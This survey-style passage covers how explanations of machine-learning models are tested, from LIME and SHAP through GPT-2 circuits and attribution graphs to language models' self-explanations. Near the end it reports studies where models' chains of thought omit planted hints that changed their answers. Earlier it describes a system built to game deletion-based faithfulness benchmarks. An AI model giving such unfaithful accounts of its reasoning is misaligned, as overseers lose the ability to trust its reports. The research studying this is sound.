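Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test a model just as strictly when its developers call it inherently interpretable. For example, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, cite a series of studies which found that attention weights do not generally give faithful explanations. This is probably because a network mixes information from different words before it applies the weights, so a large weight at the position of "excellent" may apply to information from the whole sentence.

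According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, none of which they necessarily endorse:

- Two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way. The two guarantor programs are a counterexample.
- A model reasons in the same way whenever it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.
- Each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This fails for a phrase such as "not bad", where neither word has its usual effect.

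Every explanation simplifies, so there is always some input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, since it might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

### Agreement near one input

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, builds a proxy model for the neighbourhood of a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more. Roughly, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

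Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy and w(z) is its weight. The sum is the proxy's error near the input. The complexity term, which might count the features with nonzero weights, keeps the proxy short enough to read.

LIME can recover the correct weights for the loan formula because the formula is already a weighted sum. But suppose the lender stops awarding points for employment after four years. LIME makes copies of the refused application (income 40, debt 10, two years in employment) with employment ranging from one to three years, and finds that each year adds five points. Its proxy is therefore the old formula, which matches the model on every copy. But for someone with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and ten years in employment, the proxy gives 30 − 20 + 50 = 60, an approval, while the model gives 30 − 20 + 20 = 30, a refusal.

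More copies from the same neighbourhood would not reveal the problem, because the old formula fits them exactly. A wider neighbourhood would include people with long employment, but the proxy would then fit a smaller effect per year to everyone, which would be wrong for the original applicant. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, note that LIME is sensitive both to how it alters the input and to how it measures closeness. A report of LIME's accuracy therefore means little unless it describes the neighbourhood.

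Some proxies imitate a model on all inputs. DeepRED turns a neural network into a decision tree, and Gilpin and colleagues report that its trees can match the network closely but may be large and slow to build. Even for such proxies, the rate of agreement with the model depends on the test cases. If a lender's model refuses 90 of every 100 applicants, a proxy that refuses everyone agrees with it 90% of the time but explains none of the approvals.

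### Scores that add up

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods compare the actual input x with a baseline input b, and some guarantee that

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − f(b)

where φⱼ is the score of feature j. Their designers call this property completeness, but additive completeness is a clearer name, since it concerns only whether the scores sum to the difference between two outputs. If there are many baseline inputs, their average output replaces f(b).

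Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. At each point, it measures how quickly the output changes as each feature changes. The score of feature j is the average of these rates along the line, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. In a simple version with one baseline input, it starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

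In the loan formula, a thousand of income, a thousand of debt and a year in employment each have a fixed effect on the loan score, whatever the other features are. Both methods therefore score a feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its baseline value. The table gives these feature scores for the refused applicant, whose loan score was 30, against two baselines.

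| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Years employed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 5, 4 years | 60 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
| Income 40, debt 0, 0 years | 40 | 0 | −20 | +10 | −10 |

Both rows add up correctly, since 60 − 30 and 40 − 10 are both 30. But income matters as much as any other feature in the first row and not at all in the second, and the applicant's two years in employment change from a weakness to a strength. The rows compare the applicant with different people, so the baseline works like the contrast case of a why-question. Without the baseline, an applicant can't tell which question the scores answer. Integrated gradients often uses a baseline in which every feature is zero, or every pixel is black, which may not be a comparison anybody had in mind.

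Features that interact are harder to score. The applicant with no guarantor, a low income and high debt gets an output of 0, for refusal. Against a baseline with a guarantor, a high income and low debt, whose output is 1, the scores must sum to −1. There are six orders in which to switch the three features:

- In four orders, removing the guarantor is the switch that turns approval into refusal.
- In one order, lowering the income is.
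- In one order, raising the debt is.

The Shapley values are therefore −2/3 for the guarantor and −1/6 each for income and debt. An applicant might conclude that a higher income would help a little, but it would change nothing unless their debt also fell.

Additive completeness is a weak requirement by itself, because a method that assigned the whole −30 to income would also satisfy it. It is also much narrower than completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, because scores of −10, −10 and −10 account for one applicant's result but don't show how to calculate another applicant's.

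Agreement between attribution methods is not strong evidence that they are right. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on a collection of banking queries. Both methods favoured words closely associated with the label, but some labels shared many of those words. In one of the paper's examples, "alarm" is associated both with requests to set an alarm and with requests to check one, so "check" is more useful for separating the two labels.

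### Attributions and the effect of changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. One team studying the entry requirements of cancer trials concluded that requirements with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trials' measure of patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this inference as one that can fail.

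They prove a result about all attribution methods that are additively complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

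A small example contains the main idea of the proof. Suppose three lenders treat income and debt as before but award different points for years in employment:

| Years employed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Lender B | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Lender C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The applicant has two years in employment and the baseline has four. Because the method is linear, its score for employment depends only on the points each lender gives for employment. The method is also additively complete, so this score must equal the points at two years minus the points at four, which is 10 − 20 = −10 for all three lenders. Yet one more year in employment would raise the applicant's total by 5 with lender A, lower it by 5 with lender B and leave it unchanged with lender C.

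Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether waiting a year would help or hurt. The attribution is −10 for both lender A and lender B, so the user answers "help" with the same probability, p, in both cases. They are right with probability p if the lender is A and 1 − p if it is B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a pair like A and B exists for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. They measure a user's decision rule by its lowest chance of being right among models with one behaviour, called specificity, and among models with the other, called sensitivity. For every rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

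specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Guessing already achieves a total of 1. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the applicant can receive different attributions because they differ at the baseline. Other researchers had shown that attribution methods must fail to match a model somewhere, and this theorem shows that the failure occurs in the region the user is asking about.

The theorem concerns guarantees, and a network trained on real data may seldom behave like lender B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They proved that for at least a quarter of the models in one simple family of curves, the attribution's sign is opposite to the direction in which the output moves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was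 sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test.

This poor result may partly come from how the researchers read the attributions. They took a high score to mean that raising the feature would increase the output, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its baseline. The same rule fails on the loan formula, where income gets −10 even though more income helps. A user who knows that the formula is linear can divide −10 by the applicant's difference from the baseline, also −10, and recover the correct weight. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against this common way of reading attributions than against all possible ways, though the theorem covers all of them when its assumptions hold.

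The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near an input determines their behaviour everywhere. A different method, the gradient, reliably answers questions about very small changes. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes at the input itself, which is 5 points per year for lender A, −5 for B and 0 for C. It would not show that lender B's points jump after three years. In the experiments, gradients, LIME and another local method sometimes did much better than SHAP on datasets of ordinary numerical features, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

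The most dependable alternative is to try the changes. Suppose a feature affects the output noticeably over at least a share s of the range of interest. An investigator who tests n random values from that range will notice the effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is a tenth, 22 trials are enough for a 90% chance. Bilodeau and colleagues derive s from a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The number of trials needed grows very quickly when several features change together. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 trials give more than a 90% chance of detecting a small effect.

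*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It treats Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as less surprising because it concerns highly nonlinear models, although the models in their proof need only a few linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For the guarantor lender, one score for high income and low debt together would at least show that neither is enough alone.

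### Deleting the evidence

An explanation of a text classifier is often a highlighted passage, which researchers call a rationale. To test it, they delete parts of the text and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues included two such tests in ERASER, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer.

Sufficiency tests whether the highlighted passage is enough for the model's output. Comprehensiveness tests whether the passage includes all the features the model needed. If f(x) is the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the full text x, and r is the highlighted passage, then

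sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives the sentence the explanation highlights 0.85 on its own, and the rest of the review 0.30. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With these formulas, a good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Many later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both, so scores from different papers are easy to misread.

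This test of sufficiency is weaker than the definition of a sufficient reason, which must fix the output whatever the other features are. The test checks only the case where the rest of the text is removed. The highlighted sentence might produce the same output on its own, but not if it were followed by "That is what I thought until the second half."

The raw scores also depend on the model's output for an empty input. Suppose the classifier gives an empty review 0.60, a highlighted sentence 0.75 and the full review 0.90. The sentence closes only half of the gap between the empty review and the full one, although its sufficiency of 0.15 looks fairly good. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses a normalised score that takes the empty input into account, which would be 0.5 here.

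ERASER also measures how much the highlights overlap with the evidence that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues treat this overlap as a measure of plausibility, since a model may reach its answer from other words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that passages marked by people did not necessarily score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and their scores could depend on the model. A method that learns to imitate human highlights may therefore score worse on faithfulness.

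Researchers disagree on what the deletion tests measure. ERASER uses them to measure faithfulness, while *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* lists very similar tests under output-completeness. The difference matters when a text contains more evidence than the model needs.

### When deletion misleads

A review might contain two enthusiastic sentences, either of which is enough for a positive label. Suppose the classifier scores the review 0.95 with both sentences, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.50 with neither. An explanation that highlights only the first sentence has a sufficiency of 0.01, which is excellent. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.01, which is very poor, because the review still scores 0.94 when the first sentence is removed.

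The low score correctly indicates that the explanation is incomplete, since it left out half of the evidence. But the score is misleading as a measure of faithfulness, because the model may well have used the highlighted sentence. The same problem arose with the approved applicant who had a guarantor, a high income and low debt, and the remedy is the same, which here means deleting both sentences together. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.45 when both are highlighted, but a long text has far too many combinations of sentences to try.

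Deletion also produces texts unlike any the model saw in training. A classifier trained on whole reviews may behave unpredictably on a review with every tenth word missing, so its confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because evidence was removed. For a loan model, deletion is not well defined, because the formula needs a number for debt. Replacing the debt with zero would describe an applicant with no debt, whom the lender would approve.

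Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much this can distort the scores. They trained an additional network to recognise whether a text was a full review, a highlighted passage or a review with the passage removed. Full reviews went to the original classifier as usual. For a highlighted passage, the system reported complete confidence in the label, and for the remainder it reported none. The system's labels and highlights for full reviews stayed the same, but its scores rose sharply:

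| Highlighting method | Dataset | Comprehensiveness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Film reviews | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | Film reviews | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | Film reviews | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes-or-no questions | 0.03 | 0.73 |

With this trick, random highlights scored higher than any genuine method did without it. If a model's confidence in the full text is c, it can fall by at most c when the highlight is removed and rise by at most 1 − c when only the highlight remains, so the two scores, with the sign of sufficiency reversed, can add up to at most 1. For LIME on the yes-or-no questions, the trick raised the total from 0.16 to 1.00.

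The experiment shows that the scores depend on how a model treats mutilated texts, which can't be determined from its behaviour on real texts. It doesn't show that ordinary scores are wrong by this much, because developers are unlikely to add such a detector by accident.

Hsia and colleagues also examined attempts to fix the problem. Some researchers delete the important features from the training data and retrain, so that the altered texts are no longer unusual, but the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain. Others add texts with random gaps to the original training data. EVAL-X leaves the original model unchanged and uses a separate evaluator, trained on texts with random gaps, to score the highlights. Its designers wanted it to detect systems that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.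 Hsia and colleagues built two encoding schemes that still earned the best possible scores.

Researchers still use the deletion scores. In 2025, Conti and colleagues used them to evaluate a method that ranks features using counterfactuals. For each patient in two medical datasets, they generated 50 altered inputs that changed the model's output and 50 that didn't. A feature ranks highly if its values in the first group overlap little with its values in the second. They report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than established methods, and conclude that their explanations are more faithful. They also acknowledge that attribution methods often rank features differently and that there is no accepted correct ranking to compare them with. The higher scores are some evidence that the method finds influential features, but they have the same weaknesses as any other deletion scores.

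### Tests with a known answer

Researchers do know the correct explanation when they already understand the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes several tests that use this knowledge. In a white-box check, researchers might run LIME on the loan formula and see whether it recovers the weights 1, −2 and 5. In a synthetic data check, they construct a dataset that a model should be able to solve in only one way, then test whether the explanation identifies that solution. They must first confirm that the model is almost perfectly accurate, because otherwise it may not have learned the intended solution.

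Another test randomly scrambles the network's parameters. If a salience map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. A change in the map is much weaker evidence that it does, because the map would also change if the method produced new random noise for every network.

These tests avoid much of the uncertainty about deletion, but their results may not carry over to other models. LIME can recover the loan formula exactly, but if the lender stops awarding points for employment beyond four years, LIME misjudges applicants with long employment. Large neural networks have far more of these changes in slope, and nobody knows in advance where they are.

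## Completeness of explanations of a network's internals

The two guarantor programs agree on every application, so someone could tell them apart only by watching them run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability similarly try to explain neural networks by the internal steps that lead to an output. Their explanations usually describe a circuit, a part of the network proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour.

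### Changing a value inside the network

To find out whether an internal part matters, an investigator can run the network on one input and replace that part's value with the value it had on another input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this activation patching. They define the effect of a set of parts S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(output on x) − M(output on x with the values of S replaced)

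where M is a number computed from the output, such as a loan score.

Suppose a small network computes the loan formula (income − 2 × debt + 5 × years employed, with approval at 40), and one of its units holds the debt penalty, 2 × debt. For the refused applicant, whose debt is 10, the unit holds 20 and the score is 30. For the neighbour who differs only in owing 2, the unit holds 4. If the investigator replaces the 20 with this 4 while the network processes the refused application, the score becomes 40 − 4 + 10 = 46, and the network approves the loan. The effect is 30 − 46 = −16. This is also a counterfactual, but it changes a value inside the network instead of on the application form.

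Changing a value inside the network can isolate one route through it. If a second unit also used the debt, changing the debt on the form would alter both units, whereas the patch alters only one. Path patching is more selective, replacing a value only where it feeds into particular parts of the network. But a patch can create a state that no application would produce, with one unit set for a debt of 2 and the other for a debt of 10. The network may behave oddly in such a state, just as a text classifier may on a review with words missing.

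### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching to study GPT-2 small, a language model tiny by current standards. They gave it sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that researchers still use the task as a test case, partly because success is easy to score.

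Why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" is a contrastive question. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's logit. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

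GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Between the layers of heads are blocks of neurons called MLPs. The researchers started at the model's output and worked backwards. They replaced each head's output with the one it produced when the same sentence contained three unrelated names, and looked for heads where this reduced the logit difference. Then they searched for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on.

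The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to direct the final group, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. In one test of these proposed roles, the researchers simulated a name mover reading a name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

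### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To measure what the circuit does by itself, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the other heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name occurs at a certain position.

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is working, and F(M) the average for the full model. C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K knocked out. The researchers then set three criteria:

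- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere and requires only that the circuit perform about as well as the model on average. Completeness is much more demanding, because the circuit and the model must also respond in the same way when the same components are disabled in both.

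A circuit can be faithful but incomplete when a network has redundant paths. Suppose a network approves a loan if path A or path B is active. Path A detects a guarantor, and path B detects a high income together with low debt. An applicant who has all three activates both paths. A circuit that contains only A also approves this applicant, so its faithfulness is perfect. But if an investigator removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit refuses while the model still approves through B. With approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the difference is |0 − 1| = 1, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both paths passes this test because it agrees with the model whether the investigator removes A, B or both.

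The same case shows why minimality is worded as it is. Removing either A or B alone from the two-path circuit changes nothing, so both would seem superfluous in a simpler test that removes one component at a time. But if the investigator removes B first, removing A turns the approval into a refusal. A complete circuit may therefore contain more than a sufficient reason does. The guarantor is a sufficient reason for this approval, but an account of the network that covered only the guarantor would omit a working path.

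Automatic searches can miss a path through a network when another path can produce the same result. A method called ACDC starts at the output and cuts each connection whose replacement changes the result by less than a chosen threshold. If path A or path B alone were enough to produce an approval, ACDC would cut whichever it tested first and keep the other. Barez and colleagues list this sensitivity to order among the method's limitations.

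### How the GPT-2 circuit did

The circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every part passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues had found redundancy while building the circuit. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Unlike path B in the loan example, the backups do not normally copy the name to the output. They belong in the circuit because they take over when other heads fail, so the completeness test covers how the model would behave after damage as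 well as how it produced its usual output.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The researchers tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit and the model behaved similarly. They then built subsets one part at a time to maximize the disagreement between the circuit and the model, which produced differences of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test, and the researchers could not easily interpret the subsets that caused it to fail.

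The score of 87% also depends on parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. The researchers left the MLPs working when they measured this score, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The explanation based on the 26 heads covers how information moves between words, but much of the other computation the task relies on remains unexplained.

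Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable the parts outside the circuit. Suppose a unit in the loan network adds 10 points to every application, and researchers leave it out of the circuit. The circuit looks unfaithful if they set the unit's output to zero, because every score drops by 10 points, but it looks faithful if they replace the output with its value from another application, because no score changes. The post *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes this point about any part whose output is constant but not zero. Another post, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, identifies six ways such experiments vary and reports that the scores of three published circuits, including the GPT-2 one, are highly sensitive to these details.

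### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A single attention head or neuron may do several unrelated jobs, which makes it an awkward unit for an explanation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a method from the AI company Anthropic that uses smaller units. They build a replacement model, a proxy in which millions of learned features take over the work of the MLPs. Only a small number of features are active on any one word. Training minimises

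error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets the importance of keeping few features active. LIME balances error against complexity in a similar way, but here the proxy has to imitate every layer, not just the final output.

The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and its most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate could be different on ordinary text.

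To study one prompt, they build a more exact local version. They hold the original model's attention patterns fixed, which determine where each head takes information from, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original values. The error terms guarantee that the local version gives exactly the same output as the original, however poor the features are, so the matching output is not evidence for the explanation.

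An attribution graph is a map of this local version. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the value

activation of s × weight from s to t

and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Additive completeness therefore holds at each feature, provided the error terms count. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output and group similar features by hand.

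In one example, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one route that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activation of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. This fits with a separate route for last digits. But when they did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The graph therefore predicted the general effect better than the exact answer.

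### What the graph's scores measure

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use to evaluate a graph. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or words rather than error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the words rather than from error terms.

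Suppose a word affects the output through a chain of five links, and every node on the chain gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error term. The completeness score is 0.90. The replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because 10% of the remaining influence is lost at every link.

Real graphs show a similar difference. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When they used features that each write to only one layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Such features tend to produce longer chains, which probably explains much of the drop in the replacement score.

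Scores from different tools may not be comparable. The score on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, counts only the features that a user has selected and grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

Error terms have no incoming edges, so an investigator can't trace an output back past them. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph can't show how those words led to the refusal.

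Other gaps do not lower the scores. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, "B", back to the option labelled B, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer may depend on suppressing a feature that would otherwise have led the model to answer "I don't know".

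The replacement model may also reach the right values by a different mechanism than the original model. To check this, the researchers switched off features in the original model and measured the effect on later ones. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The researchers also introduced the same disturbances into the local version and the original. The results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

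A companion paper by Lindsey and others applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a site that summarises AI research. The published cases were therefore selected from the successes, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose cases where it mattered less that the method does not explain attention.

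### Five dimensions of evaluation

Because researchers test circuits, features and graphs in different ways, Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether the scores given to internal parts match the effects of intervening on them. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. Stability is whether the findings hold under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random start or a paraphrased prompt. Causal validity is whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether they affect it more than they affect other behaviours. Human interpretability is whether people can understand and use the result, for example to predict what the model will do.

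Under completeness, the survey gives three formulas. Loss recovery applies to methods that reconstruct a network's internal values. A model's loss measures its prediction error, and the formula is

loss recovery = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

where L_original is the model's normal loss, L_reconstructed is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the real values, and L_ablated is its loss when zeros, averages or random noise replace them. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.4. If zeros raise the loss to 6.0, loss recovery is (2.4 − 6.0) / (2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9. If averages raise it only to 3.0, loss recovery is 0.6. The reconstruction is the same in both cases, so a reported recovery of 90% means little unless the researchers also state what they compared it with.

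Behavioural coverage is the share of inputs on which intervening on the identified parts S has an effect of at least some threshold τ:

coverage = share of inputs x with |s(S, x)| ≥ τ

Coverage shows how widely the parts matter, but not whether they are the whole mechanism. For example, a layer that all information has to pass through would have nearly full coverage on almost any behaviour.

The third measure is unexplained variance. If h is a list of internal values, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ its average over the inputs, then

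unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences. A value of 0.1 means that the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variation, but that tenth could include the detail that decides the output. In the *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* experiments, the set of features with the best completeness and replacement scores reconstructed the model's internal values slightly less accurately than one of its rivals.

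One measure is not enough to evaluate an explanation of the two-path loan network. Among applicants who qualify both ways, path A alone reproduces every approval, so its sufficiency is 1. Removing A changes no decision, so its necessity and behavioural coverage are both 0. An investigator who reported only sufficiency would call the explanation excellent, while one who reported only coverage might conclude that A does nothing. Both would miss path B unless they tested the paths together, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires.

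Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones and that thresholds such as τ may be arbitrary. Evaluating all five dimensions takes substantial resources, human studies are slow and subjective, and a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Loss recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which makes it harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point for common standards.

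### Rival circuits and rare inputs

Even a very high recovery score does not rule out that a different circuit would score as well. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and some heads that make the correct name less likely. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their preferred circuit's was off by 0.46. This may be because the effects of the omitted helpful and harmful heads roughly cancel. Knocking out random subsets and whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly in the hardest test.

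A score averaged over many inputs can also hide a mechanism that the network seldom uses. Suppose a lender's network uses one mechanism for 99% of applications and another for the 1% with foreign income. A circuit that contains only the first mechanism could reproduce 99% of the decisions and still be wrong about every applicant with foreign income. Barez and colleagues warn that parts of the network outside a circuit may handle such rare cases.

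Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find unusual inputs for GPT-2. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the correct name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. The circuit helped them predict this weakness, though they acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit. However, the circuit did not fully explain the model's behavior on these inputs, because the heads that normally respond to the second "John" also responded to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the sentences used to find the circuit.

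## Language models that explain their own answers

Asking a language model why it gave an answer takes one sentence, whereas tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and requires access to the network's internals. The model's reply is also usually easy to understand, so research on self-explanations has concentrated on whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### More text from the same network

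A language model generates text piece by piece, computing a likely continuation of everything written so far. If a lender asks why the model refused an application, the model processes the application, its refusal and the question, and continues the text without replaying the computation that led to the refusal. Information from that computation may still influence the explanation, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will.

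Ordinary training does little to encourage models to explain their own answers faithfully. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, point out that if people and models solve a task in different ways, a model that imitates human explanations may not reveal its own reasons. For example, people often explain loan refusals by debt, so a model could cite debt even if the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, add that the usual training methods reward models for knowing about the outside world and succeeding at tasks, but never for predicting how they would behave in a separate conversation.

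*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two questions about a self-explanation. Causal faithfulness concerns whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote down. Explanatory faithfulness concerns whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, and in practice researchers check whether it names the factors that influenced the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, but it may still name the right factors.

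A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by deleting parts of the written reasoning or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. For example, a model might write that a debt of 10 is too high for an income of 40, and refuse the loan. If a researcher changes "too high" to "acceptable" and the model now approves the loan, the refusal depended on the written reasoning. But the applicant's name may have led the model to write "too high", in which case the chain of thought caused the refusal but left out the influence of the name.

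### Planting a factor

*Faithfulness* tests check whether an explanation names the factors that led to the model's answer. This is difficult because, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes, the reasoning that produced an answer is usually unknown. Researchers therefore add a factor to the input themselves, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they added.

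Turpin and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in 2023. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes how researchers in this line of work add a phrase such as "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. The hint changes the model's answer, but the chain of thought often doesn't reflect it, so a reader would find an argument for A and no sign that the user's opinion had mattered.

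In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted single words or short phrases into the text given to models. In one example, a model had to judge whether a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument implied or contradicted "A tall person in a suit", or neither. The model chose "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is sensible, since the suit was black. But it explained this answer by saying that a man is not a tall person, without mentioning the color.

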